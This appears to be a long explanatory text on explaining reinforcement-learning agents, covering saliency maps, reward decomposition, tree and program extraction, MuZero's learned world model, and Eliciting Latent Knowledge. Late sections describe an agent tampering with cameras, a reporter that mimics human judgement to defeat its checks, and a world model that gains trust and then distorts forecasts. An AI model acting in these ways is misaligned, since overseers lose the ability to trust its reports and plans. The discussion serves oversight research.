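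The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to track its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's total reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not when changing the score would ruin its play.

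Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although enemies had also seemed brighter when they were close, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Moving the enemies closer or further away gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their tests covered only two games, and other agents may well have learned to aim at tunnels. The result is compatible with the success of the hint pixels, because that experiment tested whether an agent used a particular region, which a saliency map measures directly. Finding out what the agent used a region for, as with the tunnel, the score and the enemies, requires a different experiment.

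### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. Before training, the designer divides the reward into parts with a clear meaning. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each part c and chooses actions by their total:

R(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> R<sub>c</sub>(s, a)  and  Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a)

Take the robot at the wall, which gets 4 for walking round, and either 10 (80% of the time) or −5 for jumping from the ledge. Let "arrival" be the reward for reaching the far side and "damage" the penalty for falling. If the robot always climbs again after a fall, the two parts of the value of climbing are

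arrival = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × arrival, which gives 10

damage = 0.2 × (−5 + damage), which gives −1.25

| Action | Arrival | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10.00 | −1.25 | 8.75 |
| Walk | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Difference | +6.00 | −1.25 | +4.75 |

The last row shows that the robot climbs because it expects to gain 6 points from arriving that way and lose only 1.25 through falls. Saulières calls this kind of comparison a reward difference explanation. For rewards with many parts, there is a shorter version called a minimal sufficient explanation. In one application, researchers compared two speeds for a robot working alongside a person and showed the gain or loss for each of four types of reward.

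All the parts have to be calculated for the same policy. Suppose the damage estimate came from a learner trained only to minimize damage. The estimate would be based on the robot walking after one fall, so the damage from climbing would be −1 instead of −1.25. The total would be 9, which is wrong for a robot that keeps climbing.

Unlike a saliency map, the table contains the numbers that determine the action, because the agent adds them up and picks the larger total. The table therefore explains the choice faithfully, even if the numbers are wrong. A badly trained robot could estimate arrival at 12 and damage at −3.25. The total would still be 8.75 and the robot would still climb, but the table would mislead readers about how much damage to expect. An overseer can check the estimates by letting the robot climb many times and counting the falls.

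Milani and colleagues think such explanations may help laypeople understand how an agent's objectives affect its decisions, but note that a developer can't learn from them what to fix. If the damage estimate is wrong, the developer still has to find out which training experiences produced it. Saulières found only ten works that explain actions by their rewards, and eight of these use decomposition. Other methods explain an action by the states it is expected to lead to, and these methods require knowledge of the transitions.

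### Replacing the network with a tree

Another approach is to train something readable to do the network's job. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree. It needs the network, its Q-values and an environment to practise in, and it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The first time, the current policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
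2. Look up the network's action for each of these states and add the pairs to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a training set from the dataset, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

The method runs the tree because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in situations the network would never have got into, and it needs to know what to do there. In step 3, the weight of a state is its value minus the lowest Q-value of any action:

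weight(s) = V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

If the three paddle scores are Q-values and the network acts greedily, the weight is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. In a state with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9, the weight is only 0.1 because the choice of action makes little difference. VIPER is therefore 15 times as likely to draw the first state. An earlier method without this weighting needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while VIPER needed 769.

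| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Running with a simulated robot ("half-cheetah") | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The rewards in the first three rows are the highest possible. For pole balancing, the whole policy is a single question with two answers.

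The trees are not always easy to read, and Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could verify. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the rules behind any action of a large VIPER tree but could not work through the whole tree. The Pong tree also gets a list of positions and speeds instead of the screen image, so something else has to find the ball. In recent work of this kind, another neural network often does this. The observation step, which was ordinary code for Greydanus and colleagues' agents, then becomes a learned component that needs its own explanation.

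Bastani and colleagues verified the tree on a simplified version of Pong, in which the opponent is a wall and the agent loses only if it misses the ball. They used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The program found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, even though the tree had scored perfectly in its test games. The researchers could fix this by either adding one rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. They proved, in under five seconds for each fix, that the agent then never loses.

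Such a proof requires the exact rules by which the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues didn't have these rules for Atari Pong, so they checked only how far each number in the observation could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state. The same kind of check on a neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

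### The gap between the tree and the network

The original network did not make the mistake that the verifier found in the tree, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network doesn't have. The network may have other weaknesses, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing. A proof that the repaired tree never loses would be no evidence that the network never loses.

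Milani and colleagues make the same point about imitation in general. A substitute policy explains its own behavior, not the original's, however closely the two match. It also learns only from the states in its training data, so it may behave differently from the original in new ones.

The problem disappears if developers deploy the tree and discard the network, much as Filan proposed deploying the reconstruction of a network instead of the original. The tree is then the policy, so any faults or proofs found for the tree apply to the agent itself. The tree performed as well as the network in the simple tasks and about 4% worse for the running robot. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to systems with several agents.

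A program can replace the tree. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a search for a short program that imitates a trained network. People first write a sketch, an outline that limits which programs the search considers. The search starts from one program, tries similar ones and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. As with trees, the imitation can fail. For example, a program for steering a car might drive into a wall in conditions where the network would not. The method therefore runs each new program, adds the situations it encounters to the comparison, and continues the search. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the resulting programs perform somewhat worse than the networks but are still satisfactory.

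In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train a small network in the usual way and translate it into a program, without using imitation. This is possible because the network's units are simple. A unit might output 2x − y if that number is positive and 0 otherwise, which a program can reproduce by checking whether 2x − y is greater than 0. Once the program has done this check for every unit, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum.

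In several control tasks, the translated programs did about as well as programs found by imitation, and often much better. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 20 units could need more than a million cases. The translation is practical only if the network is small or most of the cases never occur. Even a short program found this way may contain a line such as "if 2x − y > 0" that nobody can justify, because the 2 came from training.

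### Checking the original network

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) keep the network and combine verification with a study of its neurons. They start with a model of the environment and a safety requirement, such as keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state below 0.1. For each state the agent can reach, their program looks up the network's action and adds only the states it can lead to. The resulting model covers everything relevant that the agent might do, and an existing tool checks whether it meets the requirement.

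The researchers then label the states, for example as critical or not critical. A state can count as critical if the gap between the network's highest and lowest scores exceeds a threshold, which is close to how VIPER decides which states matter. For each label, they measure how strongly each pair of neurons' activity is correlated and draw the neurons as a graph. They then use standard graph analysis methods, including Google's method for ranking web pages, to find influential neurons and groups of neurons that tend to be active together.

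Gross and Spieker call this a "semi-global" explanation, since it covers more than one decision but less than the whole policy. The verification applies to the network that would run, a clear advantage over a substitute. The graph is weaker evidence. Two neurons may be active together because both respond to the same object, even if only one of them affects the action. To find out which neurons affect the action, researchers would have to change the neurons' activity, as they did with the chess and Sokoban networks. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment and few enough reachable states for a computer to go through.

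### When the reward needs explaining

People often explain an agent's actions by pointing to its reward. If programmers wrote the reward as code, anyone can read it. Examples of coded rewards include the score in an Atari game and a program that checks a language model's answers to math problems.

Reading this code helped Greydanus and colleagues understand why their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly. Saliency maps suggested that the agents were tracking the corridors but not the ghosts. The researchers then looked at the reward and noticed that being caught by a ghost earned the agent zero points rather than a penalty. A better learner could still have worked out that being caught is bad, because a dead player can't collect more points, but these agents had not. The researchers could see from the code that the penalty was missing, but they had to examine the agents to find out that this mattered.

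A coded reward also needs a justification, just as the factor of 0.75 in the calcium routine did. Someone has to explain why the robot loses 5 points for a fall and not 50. With a 50-point penalty, climbing would be worth 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 points, and the robot should walk. Even a well-justified reward shows only what training favoured. The Sokoban network, for example, selected paths by a different standard from the one in its reward.

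When nobody can write the reward down, the system can learn it from people's preferences. People watch pairs of short recordings and say which one in each pair they prefer. A training procedure then fits a reward model, usually a network, that gives the preferred recordings higher scores, and the agent trains on these scores. The reward is a learned component, so its code doesn't show what it rewards.

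Suppose people compare recordings of the robot at the wall, and in every pair the faster robot also falls less often. One reward model might learn to reward speed and another to penalise falls, and both would fit every comparison. An agent trained on the first model would climb if climbing were faster on average, however often it fell, while an agent trained on the second would walk. Since these comparisons can't distinguish the two models, an overseer would have to test them on a recording of a fast robot that falls a lot, or look inside them.

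Reward decomposition helps here only if the designers built the reward model with separate parts, because a single learned number isn't divided into labeled parts such as "arrival" and "damage".

One alternative is to learn the reward in a readable form. Saulières describes a method by Bewley and Lécué that learns a reward from people's preferences as a decision tree. Each question in the tree tests the state or the action, and each endpoint gives a reward. In their example, a four-wheeled vehicle has to reach a target area without hitting obstacles, and a reader can see which situations the tree rewards and which it penalises. If the tree rewarded driving close to an obstacle, a reader could notice this before any agent had trained on it, and the people who gave the preferences could then say whether they meant that.

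## State transitions: when the rules of change need explaining

An agent's best action depends on both its reward and what its actions lead to, as with the robot at the wall. The transition function, which determines what each action leads to, can come from three sources. People write the rules of a board game or a simulator as code. The physical world determines what happens to a real robot, and nobody can print out its rules. Some agents also learn a world model from experience and plan with it. An overseer needs different things explained in each case.

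### Plain rules with hidden consequences

In Gomoku, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. The transition function is a few lines of code that check whether the point is empty and put a stone on it. An overseer who has compared these lines with the rulebook needs no other explanation of them. But the code only gives the result of one move, and an overseer usually wants to know where a policy leads after many. There are about 2.5 billion ways to place the first four stones, so reading the code doesn't show which positions are winning.

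A simulator's rules can have consequences that its programmers never intended. Suppose a simulator moves a robot 30 cm at a time and rejects any move that ends inside a wall. If a wall is 20 cm thick, a single move can take the robot from one side to the other. Each line of the code looks reasonable, but a training procedure that tries millions of actions may well find the flaw. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives exploiting a simulator bug as an example of a degenerate solution that designers want to avoid.

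### Explaining an action by what it leads to

One way to show a policy's consequences is to simulate it and describe the result. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that does this for two policies and reports the difference. Its example is an agent on a grid that has to get from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster.

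A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method turns the suggested route into a second policy. It starts with the agent's learned Q-values, Q<sub>t</sub>, and adds a bonus, Q<sub>I</sub>, for the actions in the question:

Q<sub>f</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>t</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>I</sub>(s, a)

The bonus comes from simulated rewards weighted by e<sup>−(d/σ)²</sup>, where d is the distance from the current state. The weight falls to 37% of its full size at a distance of σ and to about 0.01% at 3σ, so the second policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. This is more realistic than forcing the agent to follow the suggestion exactly, because it shows what the agent would do after being sent the other way.

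The method then uses the transition function to simulate both policies. Coordinates and rewards would mean little to most users, so classifiers translate each simulated state into concepts such as "next to a trap", and each action into good or bad outcomes. The explanation lists the outcomes that only the learned policy leads to, or those unique to each policy.

If transitions are random, the method can follow the most probable one at each step, but this could mislead an overseer. For the robot at the wall, the most probable path is a climb followed by a successful jump, so the explanation would leave out falling, even though one jump in five ends in a fall. Van der Waa and colleagues mention building a Markov chain instead, which keeps all possible next states and their probabilities.

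In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Each explanation covered either the next action or the whole policy, and gave either all the consequences or only the contrast with the second-best option. The participants then said which properties had influenced their choices. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information.

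This is weak evidence about what people need. The researchers acknowledge that the best next action on this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The study also measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped them predict the agent's behaviour.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two later methods that use consequences in other ways. One, by Lin, Lam and Fern, builds an agent's action values from features people chose, such as the estimated distance to the goal. The other, by Sreedharan and colleagues, learns a partial model of a task and looks for a condition the user didn't know applied to an action.

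### Changing the environment until the behaviour makes sense

Finkelstein and colleagues extend this search for missing knowledge to random environments and to many kinds of change. Their main example is a taxi that has to collect a passenger. An observer expects it to drive straight to the passenger, but it goes to a filling station first. The observer doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel or where it is going.

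A third party, the explainer, tries changes to its model of the environment. The explainer first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. The taxi still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The explainer then lets the taxi drive without fuel and retrains it. Now the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that the observer had overlooked the need for fuel.

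Other changes can remove the randomness from an action. Suppose the ledge is icy and only 40% of the robot's jumps succeed. Climbing is then worth 2.5 points, so the robot walks round the wall for 4. An observer who assumes that jumps always work would expect it to climb. If the explainer lets the robot choose the outcome of each jump, climbing is worth 10 and the robot climbs, so the explanation is that the observer overlooked the risk of falling.

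There may be many possible changes, and an explanation may need several of them. The method looks for the smallest set of changes that makes the agent act as the observer expected. The basic version retrains the agent for every combination it tries. A faster version starts each retraining from an earlier policy. It also tests changes in groups, so that it can skip the members of a group that had no effect.

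Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments, with at most three changes per explanation. The basic search matched the observer's expectations best, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version achieved a match of at least 84% in every environment. The observers were programs with incomplete information, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the explanations helpful.

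The method needs no access to the agent's network, so it is widely applicable, but it shows only how training responds to a change in the rules. Suppose a taxi had learned to visit the filling station for some unrelated reason and would go there even with a full tank. Training a new taxi in a world without fuel might make the detour disappear anyway, and the explainer would then give the wrong reason for the original taxi's behaviour. The changes also have to mean something to the observer because, as Finkelstein and colleagues point out, some mapping of states and actions can make any policy match any other.

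### Transitions that nobody wrote

The overseer of a physical robot can't read the transition function, so they need evidence about how the world behaves. If 8 of 10 test jumps succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. Walking is better if the true rate is below 5 in 11 (about 45%), so these tests don't quite rule it out. If 80 of 100 jumps succeed, the interval is 71% to 87%, and climbing is clearly better.

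A sample of jumps is fair evidence about the ledge only in conditions like those of the sample. If all the sampled jumps took place in dry weather, the overseer also needs to know why jumps fail, since rain might make the ledge slippery.

Jiang (2024) observes in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can study its own world model, whereas the properties of the true environment are unverifiable. Jiang thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the properties of learned models.

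### How MuZero learns its own rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which plans with a tree search like AlphaZero's but learns a substitute for the game's rules. Its network has three parts:

- The representation function h turns an observation, such as the board or recent video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state: s<sup>0</sup> = h(o).
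- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: r<sup>k</sup>, s<sup>k</sup> = g(s<sup>k−1</sup>, a<sup>k</sup>).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position: p<sup>k</sup>, v<sup>k</sup> = f(s<sup>k</sup>).

To evaluate climbing and then jumping, a robot built this way would encode its camera image with h, apply g to the result with the action "climb", and apply g again with the action "jump". It would add the two predicted rewards to the value that f gives for the last hidden state. It would never compute where it would be standing after either action.

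To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the real actions through the dynamics function for five steps. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u, the predicted value v with the later result z, and the predicted move probabilities p with those from the search, π:

l = Σ<sub>k</sub> [l<sup>r</sup>(u, r<sup>k</sup>) + l<sup>v</sup>(z, v<sup>k</sup>) + l<sup>p</sup>(π, p<sup>k</sup>)] + c‖θ‖²

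This formula does not compare the hidden state with the real state. Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately left out any requirement that the two match, because this greatly reduces how much the model has to keep track of. *EfficientZero*, an essay on one of MuZero's successors, gives the example of a self-driving car. A model that predicts every pixel of the car's video feed uses most of its capacity on clouds, waving branches and an argument in the car in front, none of which helps to plan the route.

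MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without being given the rules, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even at 10 seconds per move, although searches during training took only about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, however, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move.

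This freedom limits what an overseer can learn from the model, because two real states that always lead to the same rewards can have the same hidden state. If the robot's reward doesn't depend on whether someone is standing behind the wall, its model may leave that person out, and then no explanation of the model could reveal them.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model predicts the effects of actions well in general, as its success might suggest. They used three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 agents per task and, for many sequences of actions, compared the total reward the model predicted with the total those actions earned.

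Predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got worse over longer ones, even when the agent followed its own policy. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, presumably because it had seldom seen the results of such actions in training. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training was bad at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later.

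He and colleagues then tested how far an agent could plan with this model. To make planning depend on the model itself, they replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model and gave every action the same initial probability. With this free search, the learned model helped somewhat in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. The same search with the real rules did much better. When the policy network guided the search again, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

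The policy network therefore not only saves time, as in AlphaZero, but also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He et al. suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the model helping the network better represent policies and values, rather than from discovering new plans.

When a user asks why an agent didn't do something else, explaining its choice by expected consequences requires simulating actions the agent seldom takes. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning a transition model if nobody has coded one. This model would predict states, not only rewards and values, but if it learned from the agent's own experience, it could be least reliable for the alternatives users ask about.

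### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen image. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder made little difference to how well MuZero played overall. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had reported that an earlier version of this idea also made little difference to overall play, but made the model more faithful to the game.

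The decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and for a few predicted moves ahead, but became blurred after 20 moves. The Atari images were worse, with mostly correct outlines but blurred ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and no ball in Breakout. Errors grew quickly beyond five predicted steps, which is how far ahead MuZero predicts in training.

A ball missing from the decoded images doesn't prove that the model ignores the ball, since this MuZero played Breakout about as well as one without a decoder. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error, even if the hidden state contains the ball's position in some other form. Decoded images are also limited evidence about ordinary MuZero, because training with a decoder pushes the hidden states to contain what the decoder needs.

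Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. The tree contained impossible positions, such as one where a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and the decoder produced blurred boards for them. Some branches continued after the game was over. In one, Black had already won when White also got five in a row, but the model's value still correctly favoured Black. On average, values remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end of a game.

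MuZero plays well despite its model's many errors, partly because the search averages many values. Suppose a move is really worth 0.6, and the positions below it get estimates of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. Their average is 0.6, although each estimate is wrong. Guei and colleagues found this effect in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single estimates.

Averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. In Pong, the model consistently over- or underestimated values, and averaging made no difference, but the errors were too small to matter. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search used thousands of simulations per move, possibly because it relied more on predictions further into the future. More search in a flawed model can therefore lead to worse decisions, even when the search code is correct.

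### When the wrong model gets the better score

More training might remove the errors described so far, but Jiang shows that with MuZero's kind of loss, a false model can have a lower loss than the true one. In Jiang's example, the first step leads at random to state A or state C. In A, the action "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The false model predicts that the first step always leads to a third state, B, where both actions earn ½.

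The loss scores a model by replaying the recorded actions while the model generates its own states. The true model picks A or C at random, so half the time it picks the wrong one and its reward prediction is off by 1. The false model's prediction is always off by ½, which gives a smaller squared error on average.

| | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first step | A or C, with equal probability | Always B |
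| Average squared error | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Predicted reward for choosing "left" in A and "right" in C | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Even with unlimited data, training would lead to the false model, which underestimates the value of the best policy by half. This example depends on randomness in the environment, and MuZero's dynamics function always gives a single next state. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random environments to later work.

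Jiang's other example has no randomness. An agent takes H actions, each "left" or "right", and its reward depends only on the last one, which earns 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". A false model predicts the correct reward for every sequence except "right" every time, for which it predicts 100. If the recorded actions are random and H is 30, this sequence occurs about once in a billion games. A million recorded games would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it, so the false model would almost certainly get a perfect score. A planner that used it would choose "right" every time and earn nothing.

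Jiang considers it reasonable to object that the data leave out the important case, but replies that a loss that also checked the predicted states would catch the mistake with far less data. In the real environment, going right repeatedly doesn't lead to any special state, while the false model records the whole history of moves.

MuZero has some protection here because it keeps playing. If its search found the imaginary 100 points, it would try the sequence, earn 0 and learn from the result. An overseer who has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out can't test it this way, so they need to know how the model arrives at an unusually high prediction, even if its past reward predictions have been accurate.

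### Facts that the goal cannot find

Suppose developers have an accurate world model and want an agent that uses it to help people. They could add a separate goal function that scores predicted futures, then use a standard tree search to look for the highest-scoring plan. Christiano, who proposed dominance as the standard for an overseer's knowledge, sees two problems with this agent.

The goal function may be unable to find what it is supposed to score. If the model simulates the world atom by atom, as with Alice and Bob's room, the goal function must locate the people in the simulation before it can score whether a predicted future is good for them. An overseer that dominated the model would know whatever the model knows about these people. But this helps only if a simulation that contains happy people counts as "knowing" that they are happy, and Christiano's definition doesn't specify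 whether it does.

Scoring something easier to find, such as a camera image, can fail in a different way. In the main example of ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the images look fine whatever has happened, and a planner that scores images would rate those actions highly. Yet the model must in some sense represent the tampering, because it uses that information to predict the images.

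Developers could train a "reporter", an additional network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about the predicted future. For training, they need questions whose answers they know. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that could result. The "direct translator" converts what the model has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the images. Both give the right answer whenever people can judge correctly from the images. They differ only when the images mislead people, and in those cases developers have no reliable answers to train on.

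The classifiers in van der Waa and colleagues' grid world are a simple kind of reporter. They work because anyone can see whether the agent is next to a trap, whereas in the camera example the overseer wants to know about something people can't see.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the images. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the images, then describing that world. Its answers would vary with the internal state without reporting anything the model had worked out.

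*Finding Goals in the World Model* instead proposes finding the agents in a world model, identifying the human operator among them and inferring the operator's goals from their behaviour. Developers would not have to write a goal function by hand, but the method still depends on identifying the right part of the model as the operator. If the search chose a different agent, the system would pursue that agent's goals.

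### World models with aims of their own

The other problem Christiano raises is that a world model may itself be malign. It could forecast accurately at first to gain trust, then distort a few forecasts to steer the planner. Nobody has shown that training would produce such a model.

Christiano suggests two ways for a dominating overseer to deal with this, though nobody yet knows how to build such an overseer. A malign model contains information about its own goals, so the overseer would have that information too and could reject the model. Alternatively, the overseer could decide how plausible each candidate model is before seeing the data. It would take account of all the information in a malign model, so its forecasts would be better than the model's distorted ones, and the model would have little influence on the plan.

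Checking a model piece by piece would not be enough either. ARC gives the example of someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive and therefore examines a model one neuron at a time. Deception could still arise from how the neurons work together. An explanation would have to divide the model into parts that are harmless individually and can't combine to produce a bad result.

An explanation of a world model used for planning therefore has to translate the model's hidden states into facts people care about, and give a reason to trust the translation where people can't check it. It also has to show which actions the model's predictions are accurate for, and how many steps ahead. Finally, it has to show that no part of the model is optimizing for a different goal.

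### Looking inside larger world models

Some recent world models learn from video instead of rewards. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model and a version of it that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. Both work with internal representations instead of pixels, so the researchers used a decoder to turn the predictions into images. Starting from a single frame, the model correctly predicted that a cup would move with the robot's arm if the gripper was closed and stay in place if it was open. After several steps, the cup's predicted position was slightly too low, so errors add up here too. Part of the blur in the images comes from the decoder, which was a small network.

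A correct picture of the cup doesn't show how the model produced it. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses probes at every layer of two video models to find where physical information appears. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting representations of hidden or future parts of a video, while VideoMAE V2 learned by filling in missing pixels, which rewards it for preserving visual detail. Comparing them can show how the training task affects what a model represents. Some probes keep each patch of the image separate, because averaging over the whole image can hide where something is and when it moves.

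As with the chess networks, a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) therefore changes a video model's internal representations while it runs. It builds on work by Joseph and colleagues, who used probes to find where a related model represents physics and how groups of its neurons encode the direction of motion. The method does not require retraining the model.

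Other researchers are examining models that agents use for control. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper on an attempt to reverse-engineer the memory of DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and uses it to train an agent on many tasks.

It may also be possible to train models that are easier to explain. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) note in *world2vec* that a world model can be very good for control without capturing how its environment works. Their model learns from observations and actions, without rewards, and reproduces the true system over long periods. It has at most a tenth as many parameters as DreamerV3 and two other world models. They tested it on controlling simulated systems from images and on 71 attractors, mathematical systems whose motion settles into a characteristic pattern.

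Researchers can check a model of an attractor against the equations that generated its data and measure the direction of motion in a video. They have no such ground truth for whether a predicted future contains a hidden fault in the camera or an unhappy person.
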